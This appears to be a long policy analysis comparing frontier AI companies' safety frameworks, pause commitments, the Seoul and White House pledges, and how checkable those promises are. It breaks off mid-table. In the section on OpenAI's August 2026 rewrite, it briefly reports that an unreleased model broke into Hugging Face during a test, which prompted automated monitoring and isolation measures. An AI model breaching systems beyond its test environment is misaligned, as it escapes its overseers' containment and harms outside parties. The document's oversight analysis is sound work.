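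Anthropic did not violate the terms of its RSP by revising it, because the policy had always allowed amendments. The company says it made the change before reaching the levels at which the commitment would have become so hard to keep. The stronger complaint is that people relied on the commitment. Someone who read that the policy was "a living document" might expect new tests and different thresholds, but would have had less reason to expect the company to remove the central promise. An employee who joined Anthropic because of that promise lost something even if the company followed its amendment procedure.

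In his second post titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". This is a fair description of most of what Anthropic plans for its more dangerous future models. But it is too sweeping, since Anthropic would clearly break its word if it stopped publishing Risk Reports or removed its biological filters while version 3.4 was in force.

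The criticism continued into the autumn. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the loss of the unilateral commitments in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of decisions in which the company had given something up, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological questions aggressively.

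### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, at first reacted rather negatively to the change but came to a more positive view. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the commitment, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment but used the competitor clause to proceed, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. It could also have dropped the commitment openly and offered something else. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep.

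The second and third courses are more alike than they appear. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may still justify a risky model partly by comparing it with rivals' models, so it has the same temptation to understate its own contribution to the risk. But the new policy adds some checks, since Anthropic must describe the comparison in its Risk Report and may need approval from the board and the trust.

Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. It did weaken its commitment to stronger safeguards for later models. They explain that under the old policy, the company started from a high standard and could lower it if competitors did not adopt similar safeguards. Now it starts from a lower standard and will raise it only if competitors raise theirs or it has a clear lead.

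They also expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A report that admits a high risk but defends the release would cause less alarm than a pause, which would have been a credible warning. They worry less about this than other critics do, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Other companies might use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding reports or goals in return.

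Anthropic could have adopted two of their suggestions relatively easily: setting a minimum level of staff or investment for the Roadmap's goals, and requiring board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability. Both are process commitments, but outsiders could check them more easily than a promise to "strive". They also think that if Anthropic considers collective action the core problem, it should push harder for regulation.

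### The first threshold under the new policy

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest entry was from August.

A company meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for much of a doubling in the rate of progress, meaning two years' normal progress in one. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally rise threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two, so a company would need roughly an 81-fold gain in one year. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must also think that the trend is likely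 to lead to even faster progress. The threshold would not be met if AI merely offset a slowdown from other causes.

Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

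Under the old policy, the nearest equivalent was a threshold for dramatically faster AI progress, which people generally took to require protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic would have had to provide that protection, invoke its competitor clause or pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic has its own plans to carry out but must delay only in the situations in Appendix A. It told investors that it was "evaluating the implications". According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic was considering a further revision of the RSP to preserve human control over development even before it met the threshold.

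Anthropic then delayed its next model anyway. Amodei (2026) described the voluntary measures on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company postponed the first stage of training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment work, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay shows that a company may pause without having promised to. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and the standard for ending it, and could have chosen not to delay at all.

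Amodei also announced a small substantive commitment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research to improve later models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic va instaurer un délai d'attente avant d'utiliser l'IA de pointe*. Using it sooner would break the commitment, whatever the company disclosed.

### Is version 3 consistent with the Seoul Commitments?

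Anthropic signed the Seoul Commitments in 2024. Paragraph IV commits signatories not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot apply safeguards that keep the risk below their thresholds, and it makes no exception based on what competitors do. It also requires each company to set out processes under which it will continue developing or deploying a model only if it judges the remaining risk to be below the threshold.

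The strongest case against version 3 rests on that second requirement. Anthropic still sets thresholds and describes what would keep the risk low at each one. But it says it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations unilaterally, and the RSP includes a procedure for going ahead when the industry's absolute risk is high and Anthropic's own contribution is relatively small. At Seoul, Anthropic promised to stop in the extreme case. If the thresholds in the RSP are also its thresholds for Seoul, the two documents conflict even before Anthropic releases a dangerous model.

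Anthropic has a reasonable defence. Each company chooses its own thresholds and may base them on estimated risk or on the setting in which people use the model. Anthropic could therefore define a risk as intolerable only when the benefits of going ahead do not justify it, given what rivals will do anyway. It would then halt whenever its Risk Report failed to justify continuing. The revision clause also allows approaches to "evolve" if a company publishes the change and its reasons, as Anthropic did at length. The Seoul promise applies whether or not Anthropic repeats it in the RSP. Since version 3.1, the RSP has explicitly stated that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances.

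This defence works on the broad reading of the revision clause, under which a company may replace even its promise to halt. It has a serious weakness on the narrow reading, which fits the eight paragraphs better, because companies should be able to tell when a model has crossed a threshold, and a general weighing of benefits against risks hardly allows that. Such weighing would also let a competitor's conduct raise the level of risk that Anthropic considers tolerable, although paragraph IV was meant to set a limit. Version 3 therefore seems inconsistent with the part of paragraph IV on processes.

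Nothing so far shows that Anthropic has broken its separate promise to halt. The company judged the risk from its models in the summer of 2026 to be low, METR agreed about the risk from automated research, and the November decision concerned models that did not yet exist. The harder case may come when training begins in January 2027. If Anthropic goes ahead without the security it recommends to the whole industry at this threshold, it will have to show that the risk is still below its limit or explain what other limit it is using.

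## Which way have other companies' frameworks moved?

Other companies' frameworks have become weaker in some ways and stronger in others. When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it dropped several dangers from its coverage and loosened many procedures, but it also set stricter security requirements and lowered its threshold for dangerous hacking ability. xAI replaced a draft that was mostly placeholders with one that contained a firm limit. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or removed promises to pause.

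### OpenAI's 2023 rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tied release to a risk score. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would run the same tests with and without safeguards and score each case separately. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

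For example, a model scored high if it gave someone with basic training in biology meaningful help in making a weapon. OpenAI would then add a filter and repeat the tests. If the filtered model was useful only to experts, it scored medium and OpenAI could release it.

This was a substantive commitment because releasing a model that still scored high would have broken it. But OpenAI ran the tests itself and called its thresholds "speculative".

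### The April 2025 rewrite

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI stopped scoring models by repeating capability tests with safeguards in place, which its change log called a "flawed approach". A filter can block every question in a standard test and still fail against someone who knows how to get around it. OpenAI instead promised to release a high-capability model only when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Under this rule, OpenAI identifies the ways a model could cause severe harm, chooses a safeguard against each, and decides how to measure the safeguard and what result is good enough.

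This is a better way to test safeguards, but it sets a vaguer limit. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the blogger ailabwatch found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, but complained that it gives little detail on how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI also narrowed the list of dangers. Under its 2023 framework, a model as persuasive as "a country-wide change agent" would score high, so OpenAI could not release it without reducing the risk. Version 2 has no persuasion category. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its new criteria for severe harm, and that it would address it through its rules on political use and its investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society but denied that this let OpenAI "off the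 hook".

OpenAI reclassified nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating models as "research categories". It said that it could not fully study nuclear weapons without classified information, and that its understanding of self-replication was not yet mature enough. For these categories, it promises mainly to study the danger and improve its tests. OpenAI has therefore replaced several if-then commitments with process commitments, although it also plans to strengthen its nuclear safeguards in consultation with the US government.

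The thresholds moved both ways. Under the 2023 version, a model was critical for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. Version 2 requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a less capable model can reach the threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the critical level. OpenAI said Astra could exploit flaws in many well-protected systems, which might not have been enough under the 2023 wording. However, both versions also count a model as critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on its own, and Astra might have qualified that way.

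OpenAI raised the critical threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated a model critical if anyone at all could use it to make a known weapon, and had to reduce the risk before developing the model further. Under version 2, a model with this ability is rated only high, and development can continue under tighter security. The change follows from OpenAI's new definition of critical, which covers only new kinds of threat "with no ready precedent".

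It also raised the critical threshold for automated AI research. The 2023 version gave the example of a model that could find and confirm, on its own, a way to double computing efficiency. Version 2 sets the threshold at a superhuman research scientist, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months.

Some safeguards became stricter. The 2023 version gave examples of what tighter security "might require", whereas version 2 lists practices that OpenAI will require for high-capability models. Version 2 also requires safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI makes large-scale internal use of a model with high cyber capability. The 2023 version's main promise on misalignment was a single sentence about critical models. The ailabwatch post welcomed the attention to internal use but found the proposed safeguards inadequate.

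### Which procedures did OpenAI drop?

Several of OpenAI's process commitments also disappeared or became weaker in April 2025:

- **Testing.** In 2023, OpenAI promised tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Version 2 requires them before a release or major internal use, and during development only if OpenAI's forecasts justify it.
- **Outside audits.** Independent auditors were to check the results of the 2023 tests, although OpenAI would decide how often. Under version 2, outsiders test a model if OpenAI thinks it warrants deeper testing and if this is "available and feasible".
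- **Safety drills.** OpenAI dropped the recommended yearly drill for emergencies. It explained that it was shifting its attention to continuous attempts to break its own safeguards.
- **Monthly reports.** The Preparedness team had been due to report every month to the advisory group, the company's leadership and the board. Version 2 has no such schedule.

In 2023, OpenAI promised a dedicated Preparedness team to carry out the research, testing and forecasting, but its framework no longer mentions the team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI abandoned a procedure it had promised in 2023 but did not break the framework in force in July 2026, which requires an advisory group but not a Preparedness team.

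OpenAI added procedures too. It promised to publish test results and its reasons for major releases, to let employees request summaries of the results, and to investigate reported violations. It also promised to review the framework at least once a year, though a review that changed nothing would count. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the rewrite as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most", which explains the shorter list of dangers better than the loss of regular reports and audits.

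### The rewrite announced in August 2026

During a test in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework, citing the break-in and early evidence that Astra might be critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite.

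Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of OpenAI's existing framework dates from December 2023. This understates the 2025 revision, which replaced the central rule and most of the thresholds.

OpenAI had changed its practice by the time of the announcement. It now required automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests that involved tools, for every model at least as capable as its Sol model. If staff could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity. The company also isolated risky work from the internet more strictly and required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. It estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

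These measures are stricter than those in version 2, which mentions monitoring only as an example of a safeguard. But OpenAI described most of them as current practice and did not promise to keep them. The revised framework could turn these practices into commitments.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It does not appear to have published that framework by the end of November. The paper said companies should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally in a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they were a goal rather than a commitment.

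OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI also said it believed the responsible course was to train frontier models without live internet access. If OpenAI writes both steps into its framework as requirements, the framework could become much stricter than version 2.

The delay is awkward because OpenAI said in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became critical. It did not promise to do so, but Astra reached that level on September 1, apparently without a new version in place.

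In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet California law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, but the new document has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation overlaps with persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped a year earlier, so legal requirements seem to have led OpenAI to restore part of what it had removed.

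In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. These terms are firmer than the optional testing in version 2, but the article argues that they fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

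### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's most visible change was removing its competitor clause by September 2025, though it still considered rivals' safeguards in individual decisions. By the end of that year, it also had a threshold for harmful manipulation, a kind of risk that OpenAI had dropped from its own list in April. The two companies evidently disagreed about whether such a threshold was workable.

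Meta had a fuller framework by July 2026, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers counted Meta among the companies that had weakened or removed a promise to pause.

xAI moved towards stricter promises, from a very low starting point. Gallagher describes its February 2025 draft as largely placeholders. The full version appeared that August, six months after xAI's own deadline, and barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. This was an unusually clear substantive commitment, since anyone could compare a published score with the limit. It was also lenient, because it allowed a model that lied in almost half of the cases.

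### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on their overall safety practices. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. The reviewers relied mostly on published policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, along with a survey that five of the companies completed.

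Anthropic scored highest, with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades overall. Companies overall scored lowest on existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause if their models approached specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

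The finding fits Anthropic best, because Anthropic openly removed its commitment, and it fits OpenAI less obviously. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the framework as having committed OpenAI to a pause at that level. On paper, this requirement is at least as direct as the 2023 rule.

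It is still fair to say that OpenAI weakened the rule, except in cybersecurity, where the threshold became easier to reach. A model must now be more capable in biology or AI research before the rule applies, and dangerous persuasion no longer triggers it. Under the word "specified", OpenAI could also specify a safeguard before having it ready, although another part of version 2 partly closes this gap by requiring sufficient safeguards during development.

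The overall grades are a poor measure of whether a company's promises became stronger or weaker. Anthropic came first in the year it dropped its pause commitment, and Meta rose two places despite weakening its own. The reviewers also graded practices that have little to do with pausing. xAI failed overall but was not among the four companies accused of moving the goalposts, perhaps because it had promised little to begin with.

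Expert grading has other limits. Reviewers can see only what companies disclose, and they had less evidence on the four companies that did not answer the survey, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. The institute campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios points out that the panel included prominent researchers who share its concerns, among them Stuart Russell and David Krueger. This matters more for the letter grades than for the panel's reading of the frameworks, because others can check that reading against the texts, while a more optimistic panel could give the same evidence a B.

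Mistral told Axios that the index penalised companies that publish their models' weights. It said that its customers can add the safety controls they need, that outsiders can examine the models, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is a risk. The argument is somewhat persuasive for ordinary uses, but Mistral did not address the possibility that someone could download the weights to remove the controls. Its complaint also does not affect the finding about pausing, which concerned other companies.

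Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and took the number of replies as a sign that the companies cared. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) also covered the index, but it does not independently confirm the findings because it is an interview with Axios' reporter.

### The directions compared

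In the table, a change counts as looser if it removes a duty or allows something the earlier text ruled out, and as tighter if it does the reverse.

| Company | Date | Change | Direction | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Release depends on safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk, not on a score | Mixed: better test, vaguer limit | Substantive |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | No persuasion category; nuclear, radiological and self-replication risks moved to research | Looser | Substantive, partly turned into process |
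| OpenAI | April 2025 | Lower critical threshold for cybersecurity | Tighter | Substantive |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Higher critical thresholds for biology and AI research | Looser | Substantive |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Required security practices; safeguards for large-scale internal use | Tighter | Substantive |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Less testing during training; optional outside checks; no monthly reports, yearly drills or dedicated team | Looser | Process |
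| OpenAI | April 2025 | Published results for major releases; yearly review; more information for employees | Tighter | Process |
| OpenAI | August to November 2026 | Wider monitoring, stricter isolation and stage-by-stage reviews, with no new framework yet | Tighter in practice | Mostly not yet commitments |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | Agreements with four outside assessors | Tighter | Process |
| Google DeepMind | By September 2025 | Competitor clause removed, but rivals' safeguards still count | Mostly reworded | Both |
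| Google DeepMind | By July 2026 | Promise to pause weakened or removed, according to the index | Looser | Substantive |
| Meta | By July 2026 | Promise to pause weakened or removed, according to the index | Looser | Substantive |
| xAI | August 2025 | Limit on dishonesty in place of placeholders | Tighter | Substantive |

### Did procedures survive better than safeguards?

Anthropic's 2026 revision removed the company's promise to pause, a substantive commitment, and added regular reports, a process commitment. Companies might be expected to keep process commitments and drop substantive ones, because a procedure rarely stops them from releasing a model, but OpenAI's 2025 rewrite does not fit this pattern.

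OpenAI's 2023 framework had about eight main process commitments. OpenAI kept three in similar form: the advisory group's review, the board's power to reverse decisions, and the scorecard, which became a set of reports. It loosened the rules on testing and audits, and dropped the monthly reports, the drills and the dedicated team.

The same framework had about six main substantive commitments. Two survived: the security requirement, which became stricter, and the rule on halting development, which now has different thresholds. The other four were weakened or dropped. The limit on release became vaguer, and OpenAI dropped its promises on persuasion, nuclear and radiological weapons, and self-replication. The survival rate is therefore 33%, almost the same as for the process commitments. If the three dropped promises count as one change, the rate is two out of four, or 50%, which is higher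 than for the process commitments.

These numbers are too small to show that either kind lasts longer. The companies' revisions are also not independent. OpenAI acknowledged that its new reports paralleled Anthropic's and that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for choosing dangers. If several companies make the same change, they may be copying one another, so the shared change is weaker evidence of a general tendency than separate decisions would be.

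The texts fit at least as well with the explanation that OpenAI moved away from specific commitments, whether process or substantive. Most of the process commitments it dropped or loosened were specific, such as a report every month, a drill every year, and tests whenever effective compute doubled. Those that survived, such as review by an advisory group, left the company free to decide what the review should conclude. Among substantive commitments, OpenAI also replaced a fixed score with a general standard. The required security practices are an exception, since OpenAI replaced examples with a specific list, but that list probably also served the company's own interest in protecting its models from theft.

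## Do companies keep their process commitments?

Companies keep many of their process commitments, but some keep them late or only in part, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a commitment has been kept. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories of the Seoul Commitments had published the safety framework they promised. For the 2023 White House commitments, researchers found public evidence of just over half of what the companies agreed to do.

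### The White House commitments

In the study by Wang and colleagues, two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on the 30 indicators, using only what the companies had published about themselves. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Anthropic scored 80% and Google 77%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. Apple signed a year after the first group, so it had only about five months to publish anything before the study's cut-off at the end of 2024.

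Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, but the scores differ between the study's text and its charts. In the text, 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. In the charts, Palantir has full marks, which leaves 10 companies at zero and raises the average to 23%.

Readers can also use the charts to compare process and substantive commitments. The table leaves out the promise to build AI for the world's greatest challenges, which concerns benefits rather than safeguards.

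| Commitments | Indicators met | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Process: testing, sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, public reporting, research on risks to society | 169 of 320 | 53% |
| Substantive: protecting model weights, marking AI-generated audio and images | 70 of 112 | 63% |
| Substantive, without the marking scores of companies that make no audio or image models | 38 of 80 | 48% |

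Eight companies received full credit for marking audio and images because none of their models produced either. Substantive commitments score higher than process commitments with that credit and lower without it, so the study is not good evidence that companies keep one kind more faithfully than the other.

The differences within each kind are much larger. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations, and only five reported the results of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. All three are process commitments within the same promise on public reporting. Describing what a model can do helps a company advertise it, whereas reporting a safety evaluation may put customers off. As with the factories that Coglianese and Lazer studied, self-interest seems to explain more than the form of the promise does.

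### When is silence a breach?

As with model weights, a low score on other promises may mean only that a company published too little. Adobe, for example, tests its Firefly image generator internally, but received no credit because it was unclear which risks the tests covered. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned points for sharing information with governments, because both had public agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. A company that briefed officials in confidence would have scored zero despite keeping its promise.

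High scores can also be misleading. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

Public reporting is different, because a company that promises to publish something and publishes nothing has broken its promise. The lack of a published safety evaluation from 11 companies is therefore better evidence of broken promises than the zero scores that ten or 11 companies received on model weights. Some companies may still have an excuse, because the promise covered only certain models and allowed them to withhold results that would be irresponsible to publish.

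The scores are also out of date. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) compared six companies it graded in 2023, 2024 and 2025. OpenAI, which came first in the White House study, fell from second of the six to last, while Anthropic rose from fifth to second.

### Who published a framework on time?

The Seoul deadline for publishing a framework was February 10, 2025, when the Paris summit opened. Anyone could check whether a company had met it, and several groups did. The table combines two versions of METR's list of published frameworks, one from when xAI had only a draft and one from December 2025.

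| Record | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published before signing | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023) |
| On the earlier list | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| Draft in February 2025, final version on August 20, 2025 | xAI |
| Added by December 2025 | Nvidia |
| Published a different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

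The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories on what they had published by the deadline and gave six an F. Ten of the 16 appear on METR's earlier list, so those ten probably published at least a draft in time, and the six with an F are probably the ones that did not.

The Midas Project found that ten of the 16 companies had not fully kept the promise, including Meta and xAI, even though both had published a document. No company got a higher grade than Anthropic's B-, and the group found the risk thresholds vague even at companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft.

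*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not kept the promise nine months later. The eight evidently include IBM and Samsung, whose documents cover other matters. The original signatories have the least excuse, because they had almost nine months to write a framework, whereas the UK government added the later companies to its official list only three days before the deadline.

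The Midas Project's tracker comes closest to scoring companies against the Seoul text itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is more detailed, with 65 criteria and scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. But it takes its criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Companies never promised to meet those standards, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a company has broken a commitment. The study also assesses the content of the frameworks, not whether companies follow them.

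### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model on March 25, 2025, without a model card. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that this seemed to break several promises. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, said companies had promised such reports to the Biden administration in 2023 and under a G7 code of conduct in 2024. Google's spokesperson did not answer when asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model. The British testers had examined earlier versions of Gemini.

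Google published its safety report some weeks after the release. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The activist group PauseAI organised the letter. According to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025), the signatories wanted Google to clarify its commitments on deployment and government testing and to publish a timeline.

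Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model. But it also said the institute had received the model only after the release.

The letter's supporters make three complaints, and the Seoul text supports them to different degrees:

- **The report was late.** Paragraph VII requires "public transparency" but sets no date, and neither does the 2023 promise to report publicly that companies renewed at Seoul. Google can say that it published the report and so kept both.
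- **Government testers saw the model too late.** Paragraph I requires companies to assess risks before deployment, but to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". It does not require them to give any government early access.
- **Google did not explain who had tested the model.** This is the strongest complaint, because paragraph VIII requires companies to explain how outsiders take part, and Google at first avoided the question. But the paragraph does not clearly require an explanation for each model, and again has no date.

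PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* calls the release a violation, but that can't be proven from the wording of the commitment. Still, people used the model for weeks before they could read about its risks, which defeats much of the purpose of a safety report.

### xAI's late framework

xAI's case is simpler because the company set its own deadline. Its February 2025 draft said that it planned to release an updated version "within three months", as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes. The Midas Project pointed out that the date, May 10, had passed without one. According to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, the draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it did not cover anything xAI was then building or selling.

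xAI (2025) published the final version on August 20, six months after the draft and just over three months after the deadline. The company appears not to have explained the delay publicly. It could say that "plan to" expresses an intention, not a promise. That defence is weaker against the Seoul Commitments, under which a framework was due in February. A draft that exempted every existing model hardly met that requirement.

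The delay mattered because xAI released a major model, Grok 4, in the meantime. In July, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the model had come out without a system card. xAI had therefore published neither a finished framework nor a report on how it had tested its newest model.

xAI's final framework makes later checks difficult. The company says it "may publish" several types of information, including a regular review of whether it follows the framework. It also plans to share benchmark results from major releases with "relevant audiences". If xAI showed the results to one customer and did not publish the review, it would be hard to accuse the company of breaking its word.

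Outsiders can check only one of xAI's two numerical limits. The honesty limit uses MASK, a public test that outsiders can run on a released model. The other limit is that a model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI uses an internal set of questions for this, so outsiders have to accept its figure. There may be good reasons to keep such questions secret, but then someone independent should see the results.

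### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic has reported some of its own failures. In its October 2024 review of its first year under the RSP, it disclosed two lapses besides the round of tests that finished three days late. Its process for recording changes to its provisional tests had been unclear, and the models might have performed somewhat better on some tests if it had used standard techniques. It judged that none of these lapses had created more than a minimal risk.

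The possible underestimate of the model's capabilities may be the most serious lapse, because it could lead the company to release the model with too few safeguards, whereas a test run three days late will usually give the same result. It is also the hardest lapse for an outsider to notice, because the company has run the test on time and published a result.

Anthropic deserves some credit for its openness, since nobody outside the company could have discovered the three-day delay. But this openness also makes comparisons between companies unfair, because a company that looks for its own failures and publishes them will seem less reliable than one that never looks. Anthropic also judged for itself how serious the lapses were.

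### What makes a promise checkable?

The promises that outsiders could check most easily had a date, named a document, and said who would receive it.

| Promise | Date | Document | Reader | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul: publish a framework | Before the Paris summit | The framework | The public | Yes |
| xAI: update its draft | Within three months | The new version | The public | Yes, and they noticed the delay within days |
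| Anthropic: test at set intervals | Every three months, later six | Test results | Mainly Anthropic itself | Only after Anthropic disclosed the lapse |
| Seoul: "provide public transparency" | None | Not specified | The public | Hardly |
| White House: work toward sharing information | None | Not specified | Companies and governments | Hardly |
| xAI: share benchmark results | At major releases | The results | "Relevant audiences" | No |

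Publishing a document is not enough, because a company can publish an empty one. It was easy to check whether companies had published the frameworks they promised in Seoul, but much harder to check the frameworks' quality. This is why METR and the Midas Project reached different results on Meta's framework. METR recorded only that it existed, while the Midas Project judged whether it was complete.

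When a document has to stay secret, a specific person or body that can object, such as a regulator or an auditor, needs to read it. Companies often lack such a reader even internally. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of the 12 companies 0% for the role of internal audit, so their frameworks contain no useful information about who in the company would check that staff follow them.

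Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after signing a pledge, each company publish a report on what it has done about each promise. They praise Anthropic for a web page that does something similar. A company that published no report would then have missed a deadline, although a published report would not prove that the company was telling the truth.

Dates also have to refer to something definite. Many safety promises require a company to act "before deployment", which can mean several things. Suppose Alder, the imaginary company from earlier, promises to publish a safety report before it deploys each model, and publishes its next report on April 20.

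| Possible meaning of "deployment" | Date | Alder's report |
|---|---|---|
| Staff begin to use the model in their work | January 10 | 100 days late |
| Fifty selected customers receive access | February 1 | 78 days late |
| Anyone can try a free "preview" | March 1 | 50 days late |
| The model goes on general sale | May 1 | 11 days early |

Alder can honestly say that it kept its promise, and its critics can honestly say that it was more than three months late. A company that decides what its commitment means after the release can nearly always find a meaning that suits it, and the labels "preview" and "experimental" make this easier. Google's use of "experimental" for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows why the parliamentarians asked the company to be clear about deployment.

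Better wording would tie the promise to an event that outsiders can see, such as "We will publish the report by the first day on which any member of the public can use the model, whatever we call the release." The company could still give safety testers early access, which it may need to do to write the report. This wording would not cover the risks of internal use, such as theft of the weights or a model that misbehaves while doing the company's own research. Covering those risks would require a second deadline, tied to the start of internal use. Outsiders cannot see when that use begins, so someone with access to the company's records would have to check whether the company met the deadline.

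## Does publication restrain a company that can rewrite its own rules?

Publication only weakly restrains a company that can rewrite its own rules. People who may object can see the company change a rule, so it may keep the rule to avoid the argument. At Anthropic, this pressure seems to have helped get affordable safeguards built. There is much less evidence that this pressure can stop a company from doing something it badly wants to do.

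### How a published rule affects a decision

Suppose Alder, the imaginary company from earlier, has published a rule that it will not release a certain kind of model without a biological filter. Its managers now want to release one without it. Several groups of people can hold the decision against the rule:

| Who | What they can do |
|---|---|
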